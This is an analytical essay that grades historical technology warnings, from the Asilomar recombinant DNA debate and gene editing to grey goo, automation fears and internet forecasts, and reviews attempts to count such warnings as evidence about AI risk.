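In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the human gut bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who heard about the plan from one of Berg's students, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the National Institutes of Health. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment. Few other laboratories could have attempted it then, but in 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference about an enzyme that made joining DNA easy.

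The following July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. It also asked them to put off joining DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted to worrying about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but every laboratory observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

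About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to resume the genetic engineering experiments that had been paused. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained who would be liable if an experiment harmed someone. Berg later said that some scientists blanched, and he thought the session changed the outcome. The next day, participants agreed that work should continue under safeguards and that a few experiments should wait. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the letter calling for the pause. Since many participants also feared lawsuits and government regulation, the vote is a poor measure of how dangerous they thought the research was.

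In June 1976 the NIH made a stricter version of these rules a condition of its grants. The guidelines matched each type of experiment to a level of precaution, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed building, and banned some experiments. Companies followed them voluntarily. The NIH first relaxed the rules substantially at the end of 1978 and did so repeatedly afterwards. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that by then many people thought the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated.

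### Warnings about the biosphere

The 1974 letter mostly warned of hazards, though an epidemic of cancer could have been much more than an ordinary one. Other scientists made claims about the future of life on Earth. Allan Campbell, a Stanford biologist, considered what might happen if someone moved the genes for capturing nitrogen from the air into species that lacked them. He thought there was an extremely small chance that this would disrupt the planet's chemical cycles, a possibility that made a few thousand extra cancer deaths seem less important.

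Erwin Chargaff, whose chemical measurements had helped Watson and Francis Crick work out the structure of DNA, wrote to *Science* in 1976 that "you cannot recall a new form of life". The Luxembourg magazine *forum* (2015) quotes his warning that the experiments were frighteningly irreversible. It also describes his view that scientists had mistreated first the nucleus of the atom and then that of the cell, and had crossed a boundary they should have respected.

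Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired the biology division at the California Institute of Technology, feared the results of crossing an "evolutionary barrier" between species, according to Time's *Doomsday*. In a letter about the guidelines, he conceded that nobody knew whether there was a hazard, but he argued that any hazard would be "uniquely irreversible" because living things reproduce and evolve. His claims about the technology's importance were bolder. *Tinkering with genes* (Dixon, 1975) reports that in 1975 he announced "the dawn of genetic engineering" and warned that mankind had not yet earned the right to attempt it. A year later, in *Recombinant DNA* (Sinsheimer, 1976), he wrote that people were about to redirect the course of biological evolution. Berg and the NIH biologist Maxine Singer complained that he was doing what they considered recombinant DNA experiments in his own laboratory.

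The Federation of American Scientists, which nuclear physicists had founded, also compared genetic engineering to the splitting of the atom, calling the ability to transplant genes "no less far-reaching" (FAS, 1976). The people making this claim knew what had followed the splitting of the atom, but their comparison did not show that genetic engineering was as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

The dispute reached the public in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for experiments that needed strict precautions. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held hearings in the summer of 1976. George Wald, a Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate, opposed the research and argued that removing carcinogens from the environment was a better way to fight cancer. In *The Nobel Letters*, Lederberg (1976) wrote to the mayor to defend the research. Watson called the critics "kooks" and "incompetents".

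The Cambridge city council temporarily banned the riskier experiments and appointed a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. After months of testimony, the board recommended allowing the work with extra precautions, and the council agreed in February 1977. The city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

### Testing the feared mechanism

The main fear was an epidemic, which would have required every one of several steps. First, a laboratory worker would have to swallow some altered *E. coli*, which could easily happen because many biochemists sucked liquids into glass tubes by mouth and poured bacterial cultures down the sink. The bacteria would then have to settle in the worker's gut and spread to other people, or pass their new DNA to hardier bacteria. Finally, the added gene would have to do harm, for example by producing a toxin or by getting into human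 cells and causing cancer.

Researchers gave volunteers drinks containing K-12, the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in most laboratories, to test whether it could survive in the gut and pass DNA to other bacteria. It usually disappeared within days and rarely passed on DNA. Two British scientists presented evidence of this kind at Asilomar, but participants had little time to absorb it. In June 1977 specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that adding a piece of foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into a bacterium that could cause an epidemic.

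Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH tested the cancer-virus fear more directly. In a high-security laboratory, they and their colleagues put DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours in rodents, into K-12. Mice that ate the bacteria did not catch the virus. Injecting some forms of the recombinant DNA did infect mice, but much less readily than the virus itself. The results, published in 1979, made infection by the expected route look improbable. The historian Sheldon Krimsky still thought the NIH's few risk experiments left some core questions open.

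Biologists also discovered in 1977 that stretches of unrelated DNA interrupt most genes of animals and plants. Bacteria cannot remove these stretches, so they usually cannot make working proteins from such genes. This reduced the danger of inserting random pieces of animal DNA into bacteria, but nobody at Asilomar could have known this.

One safety measure was weaker than its designers thought. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had called for stricter limits in 1974, led the development of a weakened strain of *E. coli* that needed special nutrients and was supposed to die outside the laboratory. Years later, the Harvard geneticist George Church and his colleagues found that bacteria disabled in this way could survive on nutrients from burst wild *E. coli*, which are common in guts and sewers. The safeguard might therefore have failed to contain deadly bacteria.

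### Averted or false

Berg changed his mind about the risks within a few years. His *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation (with edits by Daniel Nathans)*, from about 1977, called the earlier fears "exaggerated and unwarranted". More than 250 studies had caused no known harm, and the altered bacteria competed poorly with their wild relatives. But he did not regret the pause. Asked about it on television in March 1977, he said "in that time and place it was the right thing to do", as quoted in Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* About 25 years later, he still thought the scientists had overestimated the risk but had been sensible to be cautious when they lacked data.

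Watson came to see the whole episode as a mistake. Cohen recalled "a sort of witch hunt" in which scientists were afraid to disagree, and Boyer thought his colleagues were regulating themselves mainly to keep the government out.

The critics can point to an argument made before Asilomar. In September 1974 the Harvard bacteriologist Bernard Davis wrote to Berg that DNA from different organisms must often mix in the human gut. He reasoned that if the resulting bacteria had an advantage, they would already be everywhere, so only laboratory workers were at risk. *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*, a 1977 essay in the Harvard Crimson, likewise argued that evolution and epidemiology already provided a good deal of guidance. The reasoning was sound for most experiments, but some combinations a laboratory could make might never have occurred in nature.

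Grace (2015) gives the fullest assessment in *The Asilomar Conference*, for which she interviewed Berg, David Baltimore and Church. She concluded that the specific dangers were close to non-existent, and that experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known this. She also noted that an unnecessary precaution does not prove the forecast was bad. Berg told her that members of his committee thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but that nobody could call the risk zero.

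The grade "averted" would need evidence that the altered bacteria were dangerous and that the precautions contained them. Evidence of the danger would have been stronger if mice had caught polyoma from the bacteria they ate, and evidence for both points would have been stronger if laboratory workers had begun to fall ill as the NIH relaxed its rules. Instead, scientists carried out what Berg in 2004 called "literally hundreds of millions of experiments", with no documented harm to public health.

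Even that enormous number is limited evidence of safety, because research that caused a catastrophe once a century on average would still have about a 74 percent chance of going thirty years without one. The absence of small accidents is stronger evidence, because dangerous bacteria would probably have sickened many laboratory workers before starting an epidemic. That absence and the experiments on K-12 justify a grade of "false" for the claim that ordinary recombinant DNA research would cause an epidemic.

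Grace also argues that even proof that Asilomar made laboratories safer, which it apparently did, would not show that it could have prevented a catastrophe. Suppose dangerous organisms would escape once a month, and better precautions halve the chance. If each escape causes only a brief stomach ache, the precautions prevent half of the harm. If a single escape would destroy civilization, they delay its destruction by about a month.

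Chargaff's claim about irreversibility was partly right, since engineered canola now grows wild along roads in North Dakota and nobody is likely to remove all of it. The catastrophe he feared has not happened in fifty years, so the claim of peril has been wrong so far, though he set no deadline. The claim of urgency was also wrong about most of the experiments that scientists postponed, which could have been done safely.

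Deliberate misuse deserves a separate grade. The organizers of Asilomar excluded weapons from the agenda, and the Soviet Union later used recombinant DNA techniques in its biological weapons programme. Baltimore told Grace that natural germs were still more promising as weapons. In 2001, however, Australian researchers reported that adding a single gene to mousepox had unexpectedly produced a virus that killed even many vaccinated mice. The claim that engineered germs could devastate a civilization is therefore graded "undecided". Some people suspect that Covid-19 came from an engineered virus. Proof of that would seriously weaken the verdict that genetic engineering poses no accidental danger, but not the results with K-12.

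### Promised benefits

*Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) said that the methods promised "to revolutionize the practice of molecular biology", though they had no practical application yet. Newspapers were more hopeful about practical uses. The Los Angeles Times' *A New Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (1976) said genetic engineering might eventually bring "rather spectacular" practical benefits, including help against cancer.

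| Benefit foreseen in the 1970s | What arrived |
|---|---|
| Human insulin from bacteria | American approval in 1982 |
| Human growth hormone | American approval in 1985 |
| Vaccines | A hepatitis B vaccine in 1986 |
| Better crops | Large plantings from 1996, mostly of crops that resist insects or weedkiller |
| Grain that makes its own nitrogen fertilizer | Still experimental |
| Repair of genetic defects | First approved trial in 1990, a few treatments on sale from the 2010s |

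Forecasts were most accurate for applications that only needed bacteria to make one useful protein. Changing a whole plant or treating a patient's own cells took decades longer. Recombinant DNA revolutionized biology and changed medicine and farming considerably, so the broader claim of transformation is "partly borne out". Sinsheimer's claim that people would redirect evolution is also partly right for crops and laboratory animals, but for hardly anything else.

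### Cloning and gene editing

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult cell, and many people expected a human clone within a few years. The bioethicist Leon Kass wrote that the future of humanity depended on whether society allowed human cloning. In 1998 the physicist Richard Seed announced plans to clone people. In 2002 a company linked to a religious sect said it had produced a cloned baby but never offered proof.

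No confirmed human clone has been born. Many countries banned the attempt, which is some evidence for classing the claim that cloning would change humanity as "averted". But the United States never passed a federal law against it, and the procedure's high failure rate was a strong deterrent. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and many cloned animals die before birth or soon after. There was also little demand, since other fertility treatments could give most couples a child. The prediction that human clones would soon arrive was false, but the claim that cloning would change humanity is "undecided" because nobody is known to have cloned a human.

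Heritable gene editing advanced faster. It changes the DNA of an embryo, or of the cells that produce eggs and sperm, so that later generations inherit the change. In early 2015 Berg and Baltimore joined other scientists in asking colleagues not to attempt it in patients yet. Weeks later a Chinese team reported the first edits to human embryos, using embryos that could not develop into babies. In December an international summit chaired by Baltimore declared that it would be irresponsible to proceed until safety questions were settled and there was broad agreement.

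Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that gives this resistance. A third child with edited genes was born later, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. China then made the practice a crime. In 2025 three organizations of scientists and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium, while new American companies were raising money to study embryo editing.

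The people who warned in 2015 that there was little time to agree on rules were right, but their appeal did not prevent the births of three gene-edited children. Claims that editing would create a genetic upper class, or free families from inherited disease for good, remain undecided. Three children are far too few to transform a population, and families can already avoid passing on most single-gene diseases by safer means, such as testing embryos.

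### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Natural proteins use left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape many of the body's defences, because the immune system often recognizes germs by the shape of their molecules. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. The scientists thought that in the worst case it could spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

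"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024) estimated that building a bacterium from mirror-image molecules would take at least a decade. It recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe, though some of the signatories had hoped to build one. The participants at Asilomar, by contrast, had dealt almost entirely with experiments that were already possible.

*If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes how 300 people from six continents returned to Asilomar in February 2025 to discuss the future of biotechnology. Further conferences on mirror life followed that year in Paris and Manchester. Scientists broadly agreed not to create mirror organisms but disagreed about where research should stop. Some wanted to forbid a mirror ribosome, the structure that would let a cell make mirror proteins. Others objected that mirror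 molecules cannot reproduce and could be made into long-lasting drugs. An advisory committee of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, recommended a worldwide moratorium on mirror organisms, though its advice is not binding.

All the grades for mirror life are "undecided". The failed alarm about *E. coli* is a weaker guide here than it looks. Davis's argument relied on ordinary bacteria having exchanged DNA for billions of years, but as far as anyone knows, evolution has never tested a mirror bacterium. Such a bacterium might still fail to spread, since most food in nature has the wrong handedness for it and it might grow too slowly. The scientists answered that some common nutrients have no handedness. Releasing a mirror bacterium to settle the matter would be reckless, but researchers can use mirror proteins, which cannot reproduce, to study how much of the immune response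 would fail.

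## Nanotechnology, automation and the internet

Nobody has built a mirror bacterium or the self-replicating molecular machine that the American engineer Eric Drexler warned about in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Some people predicted that computers would end most paid work, but computers came into use without causing mass unemployment. Most of the world now uses the internet, though it developed differently from what early forecasters expected.

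### Assemblers and grey goo

Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and rely on random collisions to join them. Drexler proposed a molecular assembler, a tiny device that would instead push reactive molecules together exactly where the builder wanted them to bond. With the right instructions, it could make almost anything, including a copy of itself. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) lists benefits Drexler foresaw, including manufacturing without pollution, something close to immortality, and the colonization of the solar system.

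Self-copying would make assemblers cheap but dangerous. Drexler imagined one that copied itself every thousand seconds. After ten hours the number would have doubled 36 times, to about 68 billion. In less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, if they had enough raw material. He feared that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and turn the living world to dust within days, a scenario that became famous as "grey goo". Drexler thought somebody would eventually build assemblers, so he wanted people to prepare defences.

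*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought the idea to a much larger public. Bill Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He had enjoyed Drexler's book in the 1980s, but physicists then persuaded him that the technology would not work any time soon. In 1999 one of them told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical, and Joy concluded that the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years".

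Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because the products of all three might copy themselves. He also thought small groups could use these technologies without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require. Drexler had suggested an artificial immune system to protect the biosphere from runaway machines, but Joy feared it might attack the biosphere itself. He thought the only realistic option was for people to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment. He wrote that the last chance to take control was "rapidly approaching".

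His main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the 1972 treaty banning them. This was a poor precedent because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that the new technologies were inevitable and that researchers needed ethical guidelines and oversight instead.

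### Dates and controls

Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) in 2002, also rejected relinquishment but considered the matter even more urgent than Joy did. In *A Time to Prepare* (2005), Treder wrote that general-purpose molecular manufacturing might arrive by 2010, "likely will by 2015, and almost certainly will by 2020". He warned that an automated factory could make untraceable weapons of mass destruction as easily as medical robots. Phoenix had been more cautious in 2003, expecting the technology within three decades and possibly within ten years, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003).

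*Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) set out CRN's detailed plan for controlling these factories. It proposed a "personal nanofactory" about the size of a microwave oven, with its tiny machines fixed inside so that none could escape. The nanofactory would need permission from a central controller before making anything, and it would permanently disable itself if someone cut the connection. Inventors could freely combine ready-made blocks of a billion atoms each, which would be smaller than a bacterium but too large to make another nanofactory from. Phoenix and Treder wanted many people to have the approved factories, because they expected a ban to create a black market in uncontrolled ones.

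### Smalley's objections

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, thought nobody would ever need such a plan. His *Scientific American* article "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots" (2001) asked how soon tiny robots of Drexler's kind would arrive, and the answer under the title was "never". Smalley argued that an assembler would need many fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. The fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

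Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His assembler would move whole molecules, whose atoms hold one another in place, much as enzymes in cells do. Smalley replied that enzymes need water and cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler then said that conveyors and positioning arms would take the place of the water, and that holding the molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and that the method would work for only a "very, very short list" of products.

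No experiment could settle the dispute, and observers disagreed about who had won. According to The New Atlantis (2004), nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides called Drexler's assemblers "less the solution of a problem than the hope for a miracle" (quoted in Ball, 2003, *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction*). In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing would be.

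During the debate, Drexler reminded Smalley of Smalley's own saying that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, while those who call it impossible are probably wrong. So far, Drexler has underestimated how long his proposed technology would take.

### Drexler's retreat

Landau-Taylor says that grey goo never frightened the public much, but it did worry at least one government. Ball reports that Britain's science minister admitted it was central to his concerns about nanotechnology. The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. In July 2004 they reported that they had found no evidence that anyone could build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned about nanoparticles, grains of material far smaller than a cell. They recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles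 as new chemicals and that companies avoid releasing them until researchers knew more about their effects. Later experiments gave this hazard warning some support. In 2008, for example, researchers found that some long carbon nanotubes irritated the tissue of mice much as asbestos does.

Drexler had stopped worrying about accidental grey goo a month earlier. He and Phoenix argued in a paper that a factory with fixed machinery would be simpler and more efficient than a swarm of self-copying robots, so nobody would have reason to do the difficult work of building the swarm. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the scenario an "obsolete distraction". The publisher's press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), presented the matter as settled, but Drexler still thought the laws of physics allowed runaway copying. He now considered deliberate misuse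 the chief danger.

His change of mind affects only part of the peril claim. If he is right, grey goo is unlikely to come from a laboratory accident, but someone might still build it, or something worse, as a weapon.

### What nanotechnology delivered

When Ball spoke in 2003, the first commercial products included transparent sunscreens and self-cleaning tiles. Since then, manufacturers have put nanocrystals into television screens to improve their colours. The most important use has probably been in the Pfizer and Moderna Covid-19 vaccines, which used fatty particles about 100 nanometres wide to carry genetic instructions into cells. Chemists have also made molecular motors, and three of them won the 2016 Nobel Prize for such work.

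All this is valuable, but it is nanotechnology only in a much broader sense than Drexler's. Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing* calls this broader sense "largely a marketing gimmick". No machine can yet build a copy of itself from simple molecules in the way Drexler described, although in 2025 supporters were still publishing plans for a first nanofactory.

### Whether an unbuilt machine can prove a warning false

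All of CRN's original dates have passed. In *CRN at Five Years Old*, Treder (2008) postponed them by about five years, making the last "2020 to 2025", and the revised dates have also passed. Joy's twenty years ended in 2020. Nobody can credit their warnings with averting the danger, because governments kept funding research, and Treder noted with satisfaction that calls for a ban had found little sympathy.

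The missed dates show that the urgency claims were false. Treder had admitted that without urgency, the group's other positions might be "only of academic interest" for a long time. The peril claim is "undecided" because it was about what assemblers could do if they existed, and they never have.

Critics can fairly object that this grade is too generous, since a warning about an impossible machine would stay undecided forever. One answer is to work out how much each missed date should lower the chance that the machine is possible. Suppose that in 2003 someone put the chance that nanofactories were possible at 50 percent, and the chance that a possible nanofactory would be built by 2020 at 95 percent. When none existed by 2020, this person should have lowered the first figure to about 5 percent or admitted that the timetable had no sound basis. Someone who also started at 50 percent, but thought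 a possible nanofactory equally likely to arrive at any time over two centuries, would still put the chance at about 47 percent today.

| Claim | Transformation | Peril | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | Undecided | Undecided, but accidental grey goo now looks unlikely | Undecided (no firm date) |
| Joy on nanotechnology, 2000 | False by his date | Undecided | False |
| CRN, 2003–08 | False by its dates | Undecided | False |
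| Joy on intelligent robots, 2000 | Undecided until 2030 | Undecided | Undecided |

Joy's forecast about robots has held up better than his forecast about assemblers. He thought the robots he described would be possible by 2030 because computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. The best AI chips are now roughly that powerful for low-precision arithmetic, though they use silicon rather than the single-molecule circuits he expected.

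### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 a group of about 35 scholars, activists and writers sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution* (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964). The group included the chemist Linus Pauling, who had also signed Russell and Einstein's manifesto. The group wrote that mankind was at a "historic conjuncture" because of three revolutions, in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", their word for the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

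The committee was most concerned with cybernation. It argued that machines could soon produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour, but that most people could buy goods only if they had a job. As machines replaced workers, those workers would spend less, companies would sell less, and more people would lose their jobs. The committee therefore wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income "as a matter of right", whether or not anyone in it worked. It also proposed large programmes of public works, housing and education for the transition. Without such policies, it expected "unprecedented economic and social disorder".

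They had some evidence. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year since 1960, faster than before, while unemployment had stayed at 5.5 percent or higher. They estimated that more than eight million Americans wanted work but had none, twice the official figure. They also calculated that private industry, through its own efforts, had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962.

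Unemployment then fell to 3.5 percent in 1969. The committee had said not to expect a substantial drop in the rate for black Americans, but the rate for non-white workers fell from 9.6 percent in 1964 to 6.4 percent in 1969. The economy had 69 million jobs when the committee wrote, about 137 million in 2000, and more than 160 million in recent years.

The Vietnam War explains some of the boom of the late 1960s, and the committee had warned that military and space spending was hiding the true extent of unemployment. That spending was about a tenth of national output in 1964. By 2000 defence took about 3 percent, yet unemployment was only 4 percent. Machines also did not suddenly become vastly more productive. The sociologist Daniel Bell, quoted in the encyclopedia article *The Triple Revolution*, later wrote that the cybernetic revolution "quickly proved to be illusory". Productivity grew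 more slowly after 1973 than before.

Congress never created a right to an adequate income. President Richard Nixon proposed a limited version for families with children. The House of Representatives passed it in 1970, but it failed in the Senate. The expansion of welfare in those years reduced poverty, but it can't account for 90 million extra jobs, so the grade "averted" does not fit.

The committee was right about some workers. Factories' share of American jobs outside farming has fallen from about 30 percent in 1964 to about 8 percent today. The share of men aged 25 to 54 who are neither working nor looking for work has risen from about 3 percent to more than 10 percent. The committee had noticed that discouraged workers were leaving the labour force. Economists also blame imports, disability and imprisonment for this rise, so automation is only part of the explanation.

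The memorandum stated explicitly that it was not describing a society that might exist in "three or four generations", which rules out the defence some people make that it was merely early. Its transformation claim was partly borne out, since computers reorganized production but did not break the link between jobs and income. Its peril and urgency claims were false. The peril it described, disorder in one country, was also fairly mild by the standard of most turning-point claims. The failure of a forecast about the computers of 1964 is weak evidence about whether machines will someday take most jobs.

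Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth reach a similar conclusion about older fears of technology in *Historical predictions that technology would bring calamity have largely failed*. But technology enthusiasts also have a mixed record, and made some of their boldest forecasts about the internet.

### Forecasts of the internet

In early 1993, when about one person in 400 was online, the editor Louis Rossetto wrote in the first issue of *Wired* that the digital revolution was bringing social changes so profound that "their only parallel is probably the discovery of fire".

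In 1996 John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. He told the world's governments that "you have no sovereignty where we gather" and that they had no means of enforcement worth fearing. He expected people online to create a "civilization of the Mind" more humane and fair than the one governments had made.

Others expected much less. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that the internet's growth would slow drastically, because most people have nothing to say to each other. He wrote that by 2005 or so it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been no greater than the fax machine's. In 2000 another economist, Robert Gordon, argued that the internet did not measure up to electricity, the internal combustion engine, modern chemistry, the telephone and broadcasting, or indoor plumbing.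 He reasoned that people used it largely for things they could already do in other ways, such as shopping and reading.

Other predictions were fearful. Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet system for connecting computers, predicted in 1995 that the internet would collapse catastrophically in 1996. It didn't, and in 1997 he blended his column and ate it in front of an audience. Since 1991 security experts have warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack through computer networks. In 2001 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people who chose all their own news online would hear only opinions like their own, which would harm democracy. The Y2K bug, a flaw in how computers stored dates, caused the most expensive alarm of the period.

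### Users, productivity and politics

The number of internet users grew from around 190 million in 1998 to a billion in 2005 and six billion in 2025, about three quarters of humanity. Krugman had forecast the opposite, and later said he had been trying to be provocative and got it wrong.

The economic figures fit Gordon's view better. American output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995 and by nearly 3 percent a year over the next decade, when companies were buying computers and going online. But the boom ended around 2005, and growth went back to about 1.5 percent a year until the pandemic, even as smartphones gave most people mobile internet access. The earlier inventions on Gordon's list had supported fast growth for half a century.

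Productivity figures leave out much of what people get for free. In surveys by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the median American said in 2017 that they would need to be paid about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year. This suggests that the internet matters more than the growth figures show. Gordon's defenders can answer that the old statistics also left out much of the value of clean water and electric light.

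Barlow was wrong that governments could not control the internet. China built an enormous censorship system, courts shut down the music-sharing service Napster, and the campaign group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. He was right that people would be able to copy and distribute almost anything for almost nothing, and that this would strain copyright law.

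The internet's political effects are large but hard to measure. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied the spread of fast mobile internet in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. They found that it lowered approval of governments, except where the government censored the web, and helped populist parties in Europe. Some of this loss of approval may have been deserved, since people could now read about corruption.

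Sunstein's fear has weaker support. Around the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta, Facebook's owner, showed more than 20,000 users about a third less content from like-minded sources. After three months, their political attitudes had not measurably changed. The experiment could not show how ten years of such content had already affected them, or politicians who compete for attention online.

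| Claim | Transformation | Peril | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wired*, 1993 | Partly borne out | None claimed | None claimed |
| Metcalfe, 1995 | None claimed | False | False |
| Barlow, 1996 | False about governments, partly borne out about copying | None claimed | None claimed |
| Krugman, 1998 | False (he expected little change) | None claimed | None claimed |
| Gordon, 2000 | Borne out so far for productivity | None claimed | None claimed |
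| Sunstein, 2001 | Partly borne out | Undecided | Undecided (no date) |
| "Electronic Pearl Harbor", since 1991 | None claimed | Undecided | False where people called it imminent |

*Wired*'s claim is rated only "partly borne out" because the comparison to fire is extravagant. Cooking probably changed the human body, and the internet has had only one generation to change anything. Even so, Rossetto described the next thirty years much more accurately than Krugman did.

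### The choice few people noticed

Barlow wrote his declaration in anger at an American law of February 1996 that made it a crime to put "indecent" material online where children could see it. Newspapers, campaigners and politicians argued about that ban, and the Supreme Court struck it down the following year. Another part of the law, known as Section 230, attracted far less attention and survived. It protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and helped American companies build services where billions of people publish without an editor.

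Funding these services with advertising may have mattered even more, because it gave companies a reason to hold people's attention for as long as possible. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, foresaw part of the problem in a 1998 paper, where they wrote that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". Google began selling search advertisements two years later.

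None of the famous forecasts of the 1990s described either of these as the decision that would determine the internet's future. Rossetto was broadly right about the size of the change, but his forecast didn't help anyone identify the decisions that would shape it. The nanotechnologists, by contrast, had detailed rules for a machine that was never built.

It is easy to name a crucial choice in hindsight, and liability law may be the wrong one, since European countries had somewhat different laws and ended up with the same American platforms. Still, early decisions about the internet were much easier to make than later ones, so a warning in 1996 that there was little time would have been reasonable. But politicians who acted on that warning would probably have passed a tougher law against indecency.

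## What systematic counts of past warnings found

Arguments from the record of past warnings would ideally rest on a list compiled by a fixed rule and then graded. In *marcel2's quick takes*, Effective Altruism Forum member marcel2 describes looking for such a list to answer sceptics who mock fears of AI by pointing to earlier panics. After asking several people who work on AI safety, marcel2 concluded that there was "seemingly no dataset which lists and evaluates" such cases, and suggested paying researchers up to $20,000 to build one within two months.

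Nobody appears to have compiled a systematic count of turning-point claims across technologies. The website Boys Who Cried AI lists 37 forecasts, made between 1958 and 2026, of when human-level AI, superintelligence or mass job losses would arrive. It covers only AI. It includes forecasts that missed their dates or are still open but excludes any that came true on time, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

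In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picked out those that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared would cause extinction. He counted between about 7 and about 80, depending on how he defined and grouped them, and none caused extinction. He then estimated the chance that such an invention causes extinction within fifty years at 0.6 to 6 percent, using a variant of Laplace's rule that adds half a success and half a failure to the count instead of one of each. The same method gave a 1 to 18 percent chance that a major invention transforms the world as much as writing or the Industrial Revolution did.

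He warns that the extinction figures depend heavily on the starting assumption, since nobody has observed a human extinction. They also don't measure how reliable warnings are, because he counted inventions that looked frightening to him, whether or not anyone had warned about them.

### Health warnings from 1948 to 1971

The best count of actual warnings covers threats to health. In 1977, Edward Lawless published a collection of public controversies over technology. In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur reassessed 31 of these cases with 30 to 50 years of hindsight. They included alarms about fluoride in drinking water, the pesticide DDT, the sweetener cyclamate, nuclear weapons tests and birth control pills. He chose old cases because scientists usually agree eventually about whether a hazard was real.

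Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, a success rate of 58 percent. Even if the 31 were a random sample of health warnings, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 41 to 74 percent.

He also looked for early signs that a warning was true, and found two. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were more likely to be true than those from government officials or campaign groups. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when the news was not already full of other health scares. Those that journalists or campaigners had hyped were right about as often as the others.

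*True Warnings and False Alarms*, a *Resources* review of the book, points to an exception. Rachel Carson's warning about DDT, probably the most influential of all, had neither hallmark. Carson had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and citizen, and her readers still remembered a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide. Mazur also derived the hallmarks from the same 31 cases they are supposed to explain. If true and false alarms are compared on enough features, a few will differ by chance, so the hallmarks need to be tested on new cases.

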